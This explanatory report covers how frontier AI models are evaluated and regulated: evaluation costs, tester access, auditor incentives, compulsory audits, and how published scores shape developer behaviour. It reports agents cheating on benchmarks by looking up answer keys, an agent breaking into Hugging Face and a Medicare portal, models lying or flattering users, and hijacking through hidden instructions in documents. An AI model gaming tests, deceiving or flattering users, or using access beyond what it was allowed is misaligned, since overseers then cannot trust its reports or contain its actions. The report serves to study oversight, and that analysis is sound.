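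Penalties differ as sharply as access does. A company gains from breaking a rule if the money it saves exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. An American power company that hid a ton of sulphur dioxide saved perhaps $150 but risked a $2,000 fine, with a monitor in the smokestack to detect the emissions. Suppose an AI developer with a turnover of $20 billion could save $2 million by skipping some tests. In California, it would save money even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation. In the EU, the maximum would be $600 million, so it would gain only if the chance of that fine were below 1 in 300. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, but bad publicity is a further deterrent under either law.

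Even a large fine won't deter developers if officials can't detect breaches, and officials still depend heavily on what developers tell them. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after incidents. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including training compute figures and evaluation results.

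Some of the evidence is already outside developers' control. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. An agent that breaks into a company may also leave traces on that company's computers, and examining them is probably the closest AI counterpart to sequencing *Listeria* from a patient. But investigators cannot identify a model from a server log as reliably as they can identify a strain of bacteria from its genome, so they may still need the developer's records to confirm which model was responsible and what its instructions were.

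The Commission could start to set the missing standard by running its own evaluations. It might choose one hazard, such as hacking, test several developers' models in the same way, and publish the procedure while keeping the questions secret. Developers would then know how the AI Office would check their scores, and a large discrepancy would require an explanation. The Commission has the legal power to do this for models already on the market, but by early December it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the spokesperson Stanciuc quotes.

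## Who runs the tests, what they cost and what access they need

A regulator with the legal power to test models, as the European Commission now has, also needs money and skilled staff to use that power. The testers need enough access to the model to get a meaningful result, and the regulator needs reason to trust their results. All of these are scarce, and developers control much of the supply.

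### What one evaluation costs

Suppose a regulator commissions a new hacking evaluation with 50 tasks, each taking a professional about eight hours. METR has paid the people who attempt its tasks roughly $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so $100 an hour is a reasonable rate for skilled labour. The other assumptions in the table are illustrative.

| Part | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tasks | 40 hours per task | $200,000 |
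| Human baselines | Three eight-hour attempts per task | $120,000 |
| Model runs | Six runs per task at $50 each | $15,000 |
| Reading transcripts | One hour for each of the 300 runs | $30,000 |

The total cost is $365,000, and nearly 90% of it goes on work the evaluator does before the model attempts any task. Building a task means setting up a mock network, writing a program that marks the result, and checking that the task is solvable but has no shortcut. People then attempt the task to provide a human baseline for its difficulty. Testing a second model on the same tasks would cost only $45,000, so regulators have good reason to share them, though the savings end once the tasks become too easy for newer models.

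Human baselines become much more expensive as tasks get longer. METR gathered 563 human attempts for the task collection it published in 2025. These took more than 1,500 hours, or about $150,000 of labour at $100 an hour. Three attempts at a single month-long task would cost $50,000.

The price of model runs varies most. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* for about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its 32-step network attack. Anthropic's list price for the model was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so ten full-length attempts would cost between $25,000 and $125,000, before any discount for text the model rereads. If the regulator's 300 runs were that long, they would cost more than everything else in the table combined.

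### Using software to read transcripts

A transcript records everything an agent wrote, ran and read during a task, and can be hundreds of pages long. Evaluators need to read transcripts because a score alone doesn't show whether the agent solved the task, cheated or failed because of a broken tool. Docent, a tool from Transluce, uses a language model to do much of this reading. The user describes a behaviour, such as "the agent looked for the answer key", and Docent finds matching passages. Kapoor and colleagues used this kind of analysis and found that some agents had searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of doing the task.

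Evaluators check such a tool by comparing its results with the judgements of human readers. They need to know what share of real cases the tool flags and what share of its flags are correct. Suppose agents cheated in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the tool flags 90% of those runs and 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 real cases and 198 false ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. The tool is still useful because, at 15 minutes per transcript, people could check the 288 flagged runs in 72 hours, whereas reading all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours.

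The missed cases are much harder to count. The tool left 9,712 transcripts unflagged, and ten of them contain cheating. A person who read 300 of the unflagged transcripts at random would most likely find none of the ten. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with cheating in up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 97 missed cases. The evaluator therefore could not tell whether the tool had caught 90% of the cheating or less than half.

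Planting known cases is a cheaper check. If the evaluator adds 100 transcripts that contain cheating and the tool flags 90 of them, its true detection rate for cases like those is probably between about 83% and 94%. But cheating that a researcher has written or selected may be easier to spot than cheating by the next model, so evaluators have to repeat the check with new examples.

### Whether costs will keep falling

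Many manufactured goods get cheaper at a steady rate as producers gain experience. The experience curve, also called Wright's law, describes the pattern as

cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^(−b).

If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Solar panel costs have followed roughly this curve since the 1970s. On the same curve, an evaluation that cost $365,000 the first time would cost $292,000 the second time, about $187,000 the eighth time and about $83,000 the hundredth time. The cost would fall to a tenth of the original after almost 1,300 evaluations.

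The evidence that AI evaluation follows such a curve is thin. Transluce says its experience with Docent fits the pattern, because working with many users on many problems has lowered costs and improved quality. But Transluce is describing its own product, and it doesn't give the series of costs needed to estimate b. Even a good fit would not prove that experience lowered costs, because the price of computing fell over the same years.

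Unlike solar panels, evaluations also have to do a harder job each year. If the tasks have to keep up with METR's time horizons, and those double every seven months, the human baselines for each task become 3.3 times as long in a year. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, evaluators would have to multiply that output by 40 within the year to hold the cost steady. With horizons doubling every four months, they would have to multiply it by about 640. The cost of routine tests with short questions, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, may well fall at the 20% rate. The cost of testing long tasks probably won't unless evaluators find a substitute for human baselines.

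### What each level of access can establish

An evaluator with plenty of money may still learn little if the developer provides only the ordinary product.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish |
|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do |
| A version without safeguards, with generous usage limits | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards |
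| The model's full reasoning | Whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal or a misunderstanding, and whether a high one reflects cheating |
| Model weights | What further training brings out, and what a thief could do with a copy |
| Training records, usage logs and staff | Whether the developer ran the tests it reported, and what its models have done outside them |

Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which is why the third row is a separate level. METR had a related problem with OpenAI's o3, saying it had received only "limited access" to information about the model, which made the results hard to interpret, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

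Evaluators need access to a developer's logs as well as the model's weights. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face found and stopped the July break-in by itself, and that OpenAI took another five days to trace it to one of OpenAI's own tests. An evaluator with the weights but not the logs of that test would have had no reason to suspect that anything had happened. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's testing unit in 2023, wants evaluators to work inside developers' teams. He compares this to chip manufacturing, where engineers measure a wafer at each step because a test at the end shows only that it has failed.

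The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) sets out terms that Anthropic proposed in June for outside evaluators. An evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report, and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. The developer could make the evaluator keep trade secrets (such as the model's size) confidential, but generally could not stop it from criticising the company. Such a review would have helped readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, who could not judge the evidence the company had removed.

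### Testing a model without seeing its secrets

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the product, and each additional person who can reach the weights adds to the risk of a leak. Evaluators, in turn, need to keep their questions secret.

A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model weights and the evaluator's test questions. It is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs a program the two sides have agreed on, and releases only the score. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the program, so each side can confirm that no other code ran.

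Nvidia's data-centre processors have offered a form of secure enclave since 2023, but enclaves are not yet secure enough to rely on against a determined owner. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from leading enclaves using less than $1,000 of equipment if the attacker can physically reach the server. The developer would often have that access, so the evaluator might insist on a neutral data centre. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than elicitation, in which testers keep changing their approach in response to what the model does.

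A developer can use cryptographic proofs to show which model produced an answer, without disclosing the model's weights or relying on a trusted chip. It first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which reveals nothing about them but changes if they change. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model with that fingerprint produced a particular answer. A regulator could use this to confirm that the developer sells the same version it tested, provided that the developer also supplies proofs for answers given to customers.

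These proofs are much less mature than enclaves because they take so much computation. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that its system can prove one pass of text through a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 proofs would take about 100 days on one machine, and frontier models are far larger. A proof also shows only that the calculation was correct, not that the questions were good or that anyone tried hard to draw out the model's ability.

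### The Gujarat audit experiment

Even an evaluator with full access may have a reason to slant its report. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with the regulator, involving 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent technicians re-measured a random sample of the readings soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

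Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully on the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors.

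Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. On a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. This modest reduction came from changing the auditors' incentives, without changing the pollution limits.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The results also depended on a regulator that could punish factories and even close the worst offenders. Factories would have had less reason to change if nobody had been likely to act on accurate reports.

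### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Like Gujarat's auditors under the old system, AI evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test, which gives them a clear incentive to soften their reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). The remark is second-hand and doesn't prove that any evaluator has softened a report.

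Paying evaluators centrally would solve less of the problem in AI than it did in Gujarat. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to access the model before release, and losing that access could end the evaluator's work. A law would therefore have to guarantee access for whichever evaluator the regulator assigned. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

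Random assignment is harder when few organisations can do the work. If only three can test a model for biological hazards, a developer will soon have worked with all of them. Assignment would still help, because an evaluator has much less reason to please a developer that cannot drop it. The regulator would first have to exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, which might leave one candidate or none.

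A government institute could already re-check an evaluator's work by repeating a random tenth of its tests with the same set-up. In the Gujarat pollution audits, a technician could put a second probe into the same chimney, and a large discrepancy suggested that the auditor was at fault. When two tests of a model disagree, the cause may instead be that one tester was better at eliciting the model's capabilities, so the evaluator would have to record its set-up in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

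### The capacity that exists

The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety. If evaluating one model for one hazard took six person-months, and all 40 did nothing else, they could complete 80 evaluations a year. That would be enough to test 20 models for the four hazards in the EU's Code of Practice, but more than 30 models had passed the AI Act's compute threshold by mid-2025. The staff also have to read developers' reports and run investigations, so the realistic number is much lower. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it would draw on the same small pool as everyone else.

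AISI is better equipped, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in public funding as of 2025. Congress allotted its American counterpart much less, up to $10 million for 2024, the unit's first year. Taylor says its small team lacked both the funding and the access to work alongside the leading developers, and he thinks that gap has not closed.

Government evaluators can also face pressure from the politicians they answer to. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that the American unit's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That would matter most when the administration had a stake in the result, such as wanting to help or punish a particular company.

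Outside government, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are all small organisations. If developers have to contribute, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to expanding them. Two audits a year at $2 million each would cost 0.8% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $20 billion. Skilled people are harder to find than money, since developers want to hire them too.

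### Compulsory audits

Lawmakers have begun to require outside scrutiny, but the schemes differ in what they make compulsory.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July | A yearly outside audit of whether large developers comply with the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September | State standards and a registry for auditors; audits remain voluntary |
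| California's November recommendations | Not law | Compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| Australia's plan | Announced in November, not law | Developers must allow independent evaluation of their models |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Tests of models that companies volunteer |

PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reported the signing of the Illinois law, which applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors get all the materials they reasonably need and must disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. They assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, even if that framework is weak. An auditor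 could therefore approve a developer without testing any models. The developer also hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment.

California has come close to requiring audits several times. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, and legislators removed similar clauses from at least three other AI bills. Business groups that opposed AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common procedures and professional discipline. That description was fair, but few firms will build an auditing business while no law requires anyone to use one.

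The two laws that California passed in September are meant to break that circle. Under SB 813, as it stood in July, a state commission would write a minimum standard and a more demanding one, review both at least yearly, and set procedures for suspending auditors who misreport or have conflicts of interest. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. In reply, the committee suggested expert working groups. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called the laws a step in the right direction.

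Two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom's advisers went much further. His office said in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent testing should be compulsory at every stage. Under the proposals, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

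In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare data portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded on 10 November by announcing a regulator that could impose significant penalties and accepting all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The regulator would work with the country's AI Safety Institute, which would supply technical expertise (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). On the day of the announcement, the government had set no date for introducing the legislation (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026), though Mills expects it in early 2027 (*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026). A duty to "allow" evaluation guarantees little until the law also specifies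 who chooses the evaluator and how much the evaluator may see.

### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and gets most of its money from their fees. The leading AI developers would fund the new body, which would test models they volunteered, up to 30 days before release. It could pay salaries that governments cannot match and hire people who already know how frontier models work.

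Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". He runs a company that develops AI with checkable results, so he has a commercial interest in stricter verification. His criticism applies more to who controls the body than to who funds it. Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund, so their income didn't depend on the goodwill of any one factory. A compulsory levy on all developers could likewise keep the body's income from depending on any one developer. But if the developers also ran the body, they could still agree on easy tests that suited them all.

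Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and approves its rules. Hassabis's proposal has neither safeguard. A developer that expected a bad result from the proposed body could choose not to submit the model. Compulsory membership, a government veto over the standards and re-checks by a public institute would answer most of the objection, but they would require a statute.

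Taylor would rather have CAISI publish its own evaluations alongside the NSA's classified ones. Federal agencies could then require any AI system they buy to come with evidence from those public tests, including the margin of error. They already do something similar with encryption products, which have had to pass a NIST validation programme since 1995. The requirement would give developers a commercial reason to submit to independent tests before Congress passes a law, but it would not affect companies that don't need government customers.

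## How published scores change developers' incentives

A published score can give a developer a reason to improve its product even if no agency makes test results a condition of purchase. It does so only if someone who matters to the developer reads the score and acts on it.

### From a score to a changed product

Suppose an independent evaluator publishes figures on how often each leading chatbot agrees with a user's delusion. Some customers switch to a chatbot with a lower rate, and a newspaper names the one with the highest. An insurer may charge that chatbot's developer more for liability cover, or an official may open an inquiry. The developer now has more to gain from lowering its rate, so it moves staff and computing time to the problem. It benefits only if the evaluator repeats the test and readers see the improvement.

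For customers alone, a rough estimate of the yearly gain is

gain = R × s × w,

where R is the revenue at stake, s is the share of customers who see the comparison, and w is the share of those who would leave because of it. If a chatbot brings in $1 billion, 5% of customers see the figures and 10% of those would leave, the gain is $5 million, and a fix that costs $2 million is worth making. If only 1% see them, the gain is $1 million and the developer does better to ignore the score.

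A fix can also drive customers away. If agreeable answers keep people using the product, and removing them cuts revenue by 1%, the developer loses $10 million to gain $5 million. Insurers and officials could make the fix worthwhile again, but since January 2026 standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude claims over generative AI, and insurers that exclude them have no reason to read the scores.

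Publication also does little if each firm can choose which scores to report, because customers may not be sceptical enough of firms that stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that sceptical customers would push almost every firm to disclose. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and customers first assume that a silent developer is average, at 50. The developers with 90 and 70 publish. The other three average 30, so customers lower their estimate to 30 and the developer with 50 publishes, followed by the one with 30. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer that it scored worst. But when Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in laboratory games, players who received no number did not lower their estimates enough.

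CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an example from AI. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, advertised its model's coding scores but reported none for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an agent. CAISI tested all three. With its safeguards on, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. But no publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against it, so a customer who treated every missing score as bad news would have been wrong about its resistance to hijacking.

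### Effort leaves the tasks that nobody scores

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. They showed that a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one whenever work on one makes work on the other harder. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers may spend less time on curiosity or good writing, which the tests miss.

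Suppose a developer divides its effort between reducing flattery (a) and reducing deception (b), and the effort costs it

½a² + ½b² + ½ab.

The last term is included because both tasks need the same researchers. The developer adds effort to each task until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns. If each unit earns r for work on flattery and q for work on deception, the developer stops when r = a + b/2 and q = b + a/2.

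| Reward for reducing flattery | Reward for reducing deception | Effort on flattery | Effort on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

When a public flattery score raises the first reward from 6 to 9, the developer doubles its work on flattery and halves its work on deception. Its total effort has risen, and it has not cheated. The last row shows that scoring both behaviours avoids the problem. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when one task is hard to measure, the employer may do better to weaken the reward for the other or give the two tasks to different people. A developer could separate the tasks by giving its deception researchers their own budget.

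The result depends on the sign of that last term in the cost. If it were negative, because the same training data made a model both less flattering and more honest, a flattery score would lead developers to put more effort into both. It is not possible to tell from theory which case applies to a given pair of behaviours.

### Restaurants, cars and surgeons

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but customers seldom saw the results. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Jin and Phillip Leslie found that, with other factors held constant, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C.

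Jin and Leslie also reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-related illness had fallen by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues, in *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations* (2005), used hospital records from 1993 to 2000 to compare Los Angeles County with the rest of California. They estimated a fall of 13.1% in the first year, which lasted through the next two. Jin and Leslie both worked on this study too, so it was not an independent check. The LA County Department of Public Health has told residents that such admissions are down 20% since grading began.

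Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the result in 2019. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades appeared, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. The researchers found the same apparent benefit when they analysed other Southern Californian counties as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its grading. With better data and methods, they no longer found that the grades reduced illness. The evidence that the cards changed inspection scores and spending is thus much stronger than the evidence that they kept anyone out of hospital. An AI developer could likewise improve a published score without reducing the harm it is meant to measure.

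Fuel-economy labels have been on new American cars since the 1970s. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel ran two experiments in which they gave some car shoppers extra information about fuel costs, and found no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars those shoppers bought. All the shoppers could already see the labels, so the experiments tested the value of more information, not the value of having any. Higher fuel prices do give buyers a reason to choose efficient cars, and the labels make it easier for them to act on it. Meghan Busse, Knittel and Florian Zettelmeyer estimated that a $1 rise in the price of a gallon of petrol increased the market share of the most efficient quarter of new cars by 21% and cut that of the least efficient quarter by 27%.

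Heart surgery comes closest to what Holmström and Milgrom described. Around 1990, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In New York, the adjusted rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But in Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein's survey of Pennsylvania doctors, 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it was harder to find surgeons for them.

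An imperfect risk adjustment can give surgeons a reason to turn away very sick patients. Suppose a surgeon has 200 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, so the state expects four deaths, and four occur. The surgeon then accepts ten very sick patients whose true risk is 20%, and two of them die. If the state's formula puts their risk at only 10%, the state expects five deaths in total but counts six. The surgeon now looks 20% worse than average, and could have avoided this by turning the ten patients away.

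David Dranove and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing the records of elderly heart patients in the two states with those in other states. They found that bypass operations had shifted towards healthier patients, costs had risen, and outcomes had worsened, particularly for the sickest. But Eric Peterson and colleagues found that elderly patients in New York did not lose access to surgery, and that deaths after it fell faster there than in the country as a whole. The surgeons' own answers are strong evidence of some avoidance, but its size is uncertain.

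Hardly any patients used the ratings. Of 474 heart surgery patients in Pennsylvania, 12% had heard of the state's guide before their surgery, and fewer than 1% both knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had influenced their choice. A score can therefore change behaviour even when few customers use it, if the people it rates care what their colleagues think.

### Gender Shades and what followed

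The best evidence that a public audit can change an AI product comes from face analysis. For the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 photographs of politicians from Africa and Europe to test how well three companies' products classified faces as male or female. All three did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In August 2018, six months after the results came out, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products, along with two that the audit had not named.

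| Product | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Each named company had cut this error rate by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates close to where the named companies had started, which suggests that naming led to the improvement. This is not proof, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, and they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs to expect, so testing them on the same set may make their systems look better than they are. Still, all three improved sharply within months, and ordinary technical progress does not explain the timing well.

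Public pressure eventually led some developers to restrict or withdraw products as well as improve their scores. In 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's gender.

NIST tests a different task, matching a face to a stored photograph, and publishes results for named developers as they submit new versions. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of searches in which the best systems failed to find the right person fell from 4% to 0.2%. Accurate systems sell better, so developers had a strong reason to improve accuracy. Some buyers care less about whether error rates differ between demographic groups. In a 2019 study, NIST found that many systems wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

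In a recent British case, the buyer of a facial recognition system preferred more leads to less bias. In December 2025 the government published tests of the system, which police use to search stored photographs. At one setting it wrongly suggested a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. According to the Guardian, police leaders had earlier ordered a stricter setting to reduce this bias, then reversed the order after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, and officers wanted the leads. The Home Office said it had bought a new system.

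### Scores for language models

Many of the scores that language-model developers compete over measure ability or popularity. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings, from which the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes, which few customers would notice, yet Steinhardt observes that developers feature their rankings prominently in announcements. (Developers also have ways of gaming leaderboards, a subject for the next section.)

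Public measures of behaviour also exist, though customers hear much less about them. ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, measures flattery. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK to detect lying, and Sam Paech built Spiral-Bench to test whether a model reinforces users' delusions. Anthropic's Petri covers several behaviours, including flattery and deception. All four appeared in 2025.

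| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| ELEPHANT | Compares a model's replies to people seeking personal advice with human replies |
| MASK | Asks a factual question neutrally, then again under pressure to lie, and compares the answers |
| Spiral-Bench | Has one model play a suggestible user for 20 turns while another marks the replies |
| Petri | Has an automated agent try out many scenarios on a model, then scores the transcripts |

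MASK compares two of a model's answers to distinguish lying from error, since a mistaken model gives the same wrong answer both times, while a lying model changes its answer. A test that only counted false statements would also reward models for knowing more. Petri has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic made it and also develops some of the models it tests. When Anthropic first used it to compare 14 models, Anthropic's own latest model came out narrowly ahead of OpenAI's.

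xAI's release of Grok 4.1 in November 2025 is a discouraging sign that behaviour scores may carry little weight with developers. xAI put the model's first place on Chatbot Arena near the top of its announcement. Its technical documentation reported that, compared with the previous version, the model's flattery rate had risen from 7% to between 19% and 23%, depending on the mode, and its rate of lying on the MASK benchmark had risen from 43% to between 46% and 49%. xAI had promised to keep the lying rate below 50%, a limit loose enough for the model to comply despite the decline. In this case, a published behaviour score neither prevented the release nor prompted a visible correction.

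Customers' preferences help explain it. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people in their experiments rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to reuse the model that gave them. Reducing a model's flattery therefore takes away something many customers enjoy, unlike improving a car's fuel economy, which saves drivers money.

A public scandal prompted OpenAI to change a model that flattered users. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model praise almost anything, including plainly dangerous plans. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, that people in a small trial had liked the new version, and that it had not tested for flattery before release. It then added such a test. By its own measurements, flattering replies fell from more than 14%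 with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, released that August. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers and promised to make GPT-5 warmer.

In this case the measurement came after the reaction. It may still be useful, because a company that checks for flattery before every release is less likely to repeat the mistake, but OpenAI runs the checks and produces the figures itself. In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general wrote to the leading developers about flattering and delusional answers and asked them to allow independent audits. These officials can sue, and they are more likely to act on a poor behaviour score than customers who like being flattered.

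### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot publicised a lower score on a test of hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve general programming skill. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the version trained without this material scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with it.

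Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%. Moonshot therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would slow an attacker down. But the new model would still be a very large improvement for an attacker who had been using K3.

The choice of method is sensible because Moonshot intended anyone to be able to download the model. Adding an ability that a model never acquired is harder than removing its safeguards, because the user needs suitable training data and the computing power to use it. Outsiders can test the released version, but they cannot reproduce the 90.5% because Moonshot did not release the other version. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a launch,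 but noted that nobody else could check the figures until the weights were available.

In July 2026, three months before Moonshot's decision, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The assessment may have influenced Moonshot, but no public evidence connects it to the decision. The Chinese government is at least as likely an influence, since a week before the launch it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

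Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open-weight models that are better at hacking than existing AI models. To follow such a policy, a developer needs comparable scores for its own and other companies' models. The policy also loosens whenever a rival releases a model that is better at hacking, because Moonshot may then release one that is equally good.

### Scores that reward faster development

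Developers also advertise hacking scores as achievements, sometimes even when the ability being measured is a reason to delay a model's release. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In August it said that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company published results on two hacking benchmarks and held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

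The Holmström–Milgrom problem is most serious when public tables report only what models can do, because this raises the reward for ability and draws researchers away from safety. A government that publishes a ranking of models by hacking ability may intensify the race it is trying to supervise, and it also tells criminals which freely available model to download.

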